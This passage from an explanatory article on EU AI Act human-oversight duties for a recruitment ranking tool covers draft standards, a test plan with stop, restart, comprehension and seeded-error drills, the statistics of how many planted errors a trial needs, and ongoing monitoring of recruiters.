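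*Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, explains that the provider must verify its oversight measures as part of risk and quality management and include an assessment of them in the technical file. The Act doesn't prescribe a test of these measures with people. The file is especially important to the retail chain because only the provider has checked the product it is buying.

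If the provider follows a harmonised standard, it lists the standard in the file and is presumed to conform, but only to the requirements that the standard covers. If it doesn't follow one, it must describe in detail how it met each requirement, without knowing whether an authority will agree. A standard would therefore spare small providers a lot of uncertainty.

### The standards in preparation

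The planned European standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3 ("prEN" marks a draft). A joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is preparing it as part of a set requested by the European Commission. A separate technical report will explain how the standards fit together, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). Older guides may point providers to the wrong document. In February, VDE still expected Part 1 of the standard to cover oversight, but Part 1 now covers only logging.

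The British standards body published the draft for comment on 30 July 2026 (BSI, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The German comment period ended on 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* still listed the text as a draft in mid-November.

A related draft on quality management, which went out for comment on 30 October 2025, gives a rough idea of the timing. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists its publication date as 31 January 2027. If the oversight standard also takes 15 months from comment to publication, it will appear around the end of October 2027, about a month before the duties begin to apply to recruitment tools. The Commission would still have to cite the standard in the Official Journal, so providers shouldn't wait for it before planning their tests.

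The draft costs over €100, but its table of contents is free. DIN lists sections on the reaction timeframe, on overload, and on cases where a person can't technically intervene in real time. There are also separate sections on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and on the transition to a safe state. Another is called "Testing for automation bias", so the committee evidently expects actual tests for it. The headings don't show whether the draft sets a pass mark. According to BSI, the draft isn't specific to any sector, so a pass mark for recruitment is unlikely.

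Two international documents cover similar topics. ISO/IEC 42105 offers guidance on human oversight, and the comment period for its draft ended on 16 February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025). TS 8200 sets out a framework for controlling automated AI systems. According to ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), it covers observing a system's state and moving the system to another state, the process and cost of transferring control, and how to react to uncertainty during the transfer. For the ranking tool, control passes to the recruiters when they stop it and back to the tool when they restart it, and both handovers need testing. Neither document is a harmonised standard, so following either one gives no presumption of conformity.

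### A test plan for the ranking tool

The provider could run the following four tests with recruiters from a few pilot customers, because its own staff know the tool too well. The limits are examples, and each provider should set its own based on how much harm a failure would do.

| Test | Measure | Failing result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop drill | Time from fault to safe state, and emails sent meanwhile | More than 300 seconds, or any email after the screen reports a stop |
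| Restart drill | Applications with the wrong status after the restart | One or more, or a restart by someone without authority |
| Comprehension test | Share of recruiters who choose the right action for each disclosed limit | Below 90 per cent on any limit |
| Seeded errors | Share of planted errors missed, and share of right recommendations overturned | Any miss in 59, or more than 5 per cent of right recommendations overturned |

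For the stop drill, the testers set up a copy of the tool with 400 invented applicants and a mail server that delivers nothing. Without warning the recruiters, they switch on the fault that rejects every two-column CV. They record when a recruiter recognises the fault, when she presses stop and when the emails stop. Suppose the chain could correct 30 wrongful rejections by telephone the same day. At one email every ten seconds, the emails must stop within 300 seconds of the fault starting. A recruiter who takes half an hour to notice the fault fails the drill, but she would have passed with a time of ten seconds if the testers had only measured from when she pressed the button.

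The testers then check each feature of the safe state, from the open applications to the "partial" label on the ranking. They repeat the drill with the ranking program frozen and with the usual recruiter away. The slowest run should count as the result, because an average might hide a shift on which nobody could stop the tool.

The restart drill starts from the halted state. During the pause, ten of the invented applicants withdraw and a recruiter decides 20 cases by hand. Someone without authority tries to restart the tool, and the attempt should fail. After the authorised restart, the testers compare all 400 records with a list they prepared beforehand. They look for second emails, lost manual decisions and scores left over from the faulty version. One wrong record fails the drill, since software that loses a decision once will probably do so again. The testers should also note how many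 staff hours the two handovers took, because managers will hesitate to pause the tool if doing so takes a week of work.

In the comprehension test, recruiters who have had only the normal training answer questions about what they would do. One question might describe an applicant with a low score and a year of parental leave, and another might describe a manager who wants to use the tool to hire an accountant. A third could be about what a score of 0.80 means. The testers mark each limit separately, because a good average could hide that hardly anyone knew the one about parental leave. If 18 out of 20 recruiters get a question right, they reach the 90 per cent threshold, but the true share among all recruiters could be as low as 72 per cent.

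Punzi and colleagues mention using surveys after release to check that recruiters interpret the output correctly. A survey that only asks whether the score is clear would be weak evidence, because the clinicians in the knee study all denied that the AI had misled them.

The last test measures how many of the tool's errors recruiters catch in ordinary work. The testers plant wrong recommendations among right ones, using invented CVs and the tool's known faults, such as losing a page. Recruiters know that some errors are planted but not which. The testers must also count the right recommendations that recruiters overturn, or a recruiter could pass by rejecting everything the tool suggests. At the 5 per cent limit, a recruiter who catches nearly every error of a tool that is wrong one time in 20 would add about as many errors as they remove.

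To test whether people notice a biased ranking, testers need to plant a different kind of error, because no single file reveals the bias. They could lower the scores of everyone with parental leave in one batch and see whether anyone notices the pattern.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose the provider wants to claim that recruiters miss fewer than 5 per cent of errors. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance that they catch all *n* seeded errors is:

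P(no miss) = (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If the miss rate is exactly 5 per cent, the chance of no misses is 0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051 with 58 errors and 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048 with 59. The second figure is below 0.05, so 59 errors without a miss support the claim that the miss rate is below 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ten errors without a miss would only support the claim that it is below about 26 per cent.

A single miss in 59 raises the upper limit from just under 5 per cent to about 7.8 per cent, and the claim fails. A provider that wants room for misses must plan a larger trial:

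| Misses allowed | Seeded errors needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |

It has to choose the row before the test starts. If it starts with 59 errors and adds another 34 after seeing one miss, recruiters who really miss 5 per cent of errors will pass about 7.5 per cent of the time instead of 4.8 per cent.

The larger trials are also less likely to fail good overseers. A team that misses only 1 per cent of errors has a 55 per cent chance of catching all 59, but an 87 per cent chance of missing at most two of 124.

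The main burden is reading time. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, as in normal use, a test with 59 seeded errors needs 1,180 files, which take 59 hours to read at three minutes each. Planting an error in every fifth file cuts this to about 15 hours, but recruiters who keep finding errors will probably stay more alert than they would at work.

The calculation assumes that each seeded error is an independent test. Fifty-nine copies of the same fault show little about other faults, so a provider that wants to make the same claim about each of three kinds of fault needs 59 of each. Results pooled from six recruiters describe the team and may hide one recruiter who misses far more errors than the rest.

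Judging by the experiments on overseers, most teams would fail the trial. A recruiter who catches 60 per cent of errors has less than a 1 per cent chance of catching all of the first ten. The trial is still useful. If she misses 24 of the 59 errors, the provider can state in the instructions for use that recruiters miss about 41 per cent of such errors, give or take 13 percentage points. The chain then knows that it needs a second reader or a better filter.

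### Evidence that a reviewer can request

The toolkit by Punzi and colleagues turns the Act into requests for evidence. It breaks Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items, with 488 guiding questions for providers of recruitment tools. The table pairs some of the toolkit's questions on Article 14(4) with evidence that the four tests and the recruitment tool's logs could supply.

| Point of Article 14(4) | What the toolkit asks | What a reviewer could request |
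|---|---|---|
| (a) Understanding and monitoring | Which anomalies must the tool report to overseers, and how? | The alert from the stop drill and the time until someone reacted |
| (b) Automation bias | Does the interface reduce over-reliance? | The share of seeded errors missed |
| (c) Interpretation | What information and tools help overseers interpret the output? | Answers to the comprehension test, limit by limit |
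| (d) Override and reversal | How does the system record these actions? | Log entries for ten overrides, with proof that the emails did not go out |
| (e) Stop | How does the stop work, and what happens to cases already processed? | The timed drill record and the mail server's log |

The right-hand column matters because providers can answer many of the questions with a simple assurance. A provider can say "yes" when asked whether its interface reduces automation bias, and the toolkit has no pass mark for judging the answer. For the interpretation question, the toolkit's examples of evidence are the outputs of explanation methods, which show what recruiters see on the screen but not what they understand. Punzi and colleagues haven't yet tried the toolkit in user studies, so nobody knows whether providers who work through its 488 questions build better oversight.

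Some of its most useful questions are about logs. One is how a deployer can show that it suspended the system promptly. The suggested method is to record the time between the first sign of risk and the suspension. A reviewer could then compare the chain's reaction in a real incident with its result in the drill. Another question is how the deployer records that its notice reached the provider and the authority, and what it did if the first attempt failed.

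### What the tests miss

A trial before release lasts days, and recruiters who know they are taking part probably try harder than they will after a year of mostly correct rankings. The chain can check for this by continuing to plant errors in live work, as long as the invented applicants can't take a real person's place on a shortlist. At two a week, the chain would need 30 weeks to plant 59 errors, but a serious decline would show up sooner. If a recruiter has started to miss 40 per cent of errors, she has a 92 per cent chance of missing at least one of the next five.

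Planted errors also make the ordinary override log easier to interpret. A recruiter might override the tool half as often after an update. If she still catches the planted errors, the tool has probably improved, but if she misses them, she has probably stopped checking.

Old results can also become obsolete because the people tested may have left. A new recruiter could work through 20 seeded errors before she oversees the tool alone. If she catches them all, the result supports only the claim that she misses fewer than about 14 per cent, but the test would expose someone who isn't reading the CVs.

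A new model may make different mistakes from the ones the provider planted. Recruiters who learned to look for lost pages may not notice that the updated tool undervalues foreign qualifications. Punzi and colleagues say that replacing the underlying language model may count as a substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment. The provider would have to find the new model's faults and then repeat the trial with those.

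The provider of the ranking tool may not even learn of the change in time. Companies that supply general-purpose models are required to give much less documentation to the firms that build on them than to the authorities. Article 25(4) relies on written agreements to fill the gap, but according to Punzi and colleagues, the EU's AI Office has not published the template terms it may recommend for them. The provider should therefore negotiate advance notice of model updates and continued access to the old version while it repeats its tests.

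After the sale, the provider usually can't watch recruiters at work either. It must monitor its product on the market, but the chain holds the override logs and applicants' complaints. Punzi and colleagues ask providers to settle who collects and analyses such data. The tool could plant the errors itself and send the provider only the numbers planted and missed, without any applicant's details. Pooling these counts would also help with small employers that would take years to reach 59 on their own. The provider should still look at each employer separately where it can, because a good overall figure may include an employer whose recruiters approve everything.
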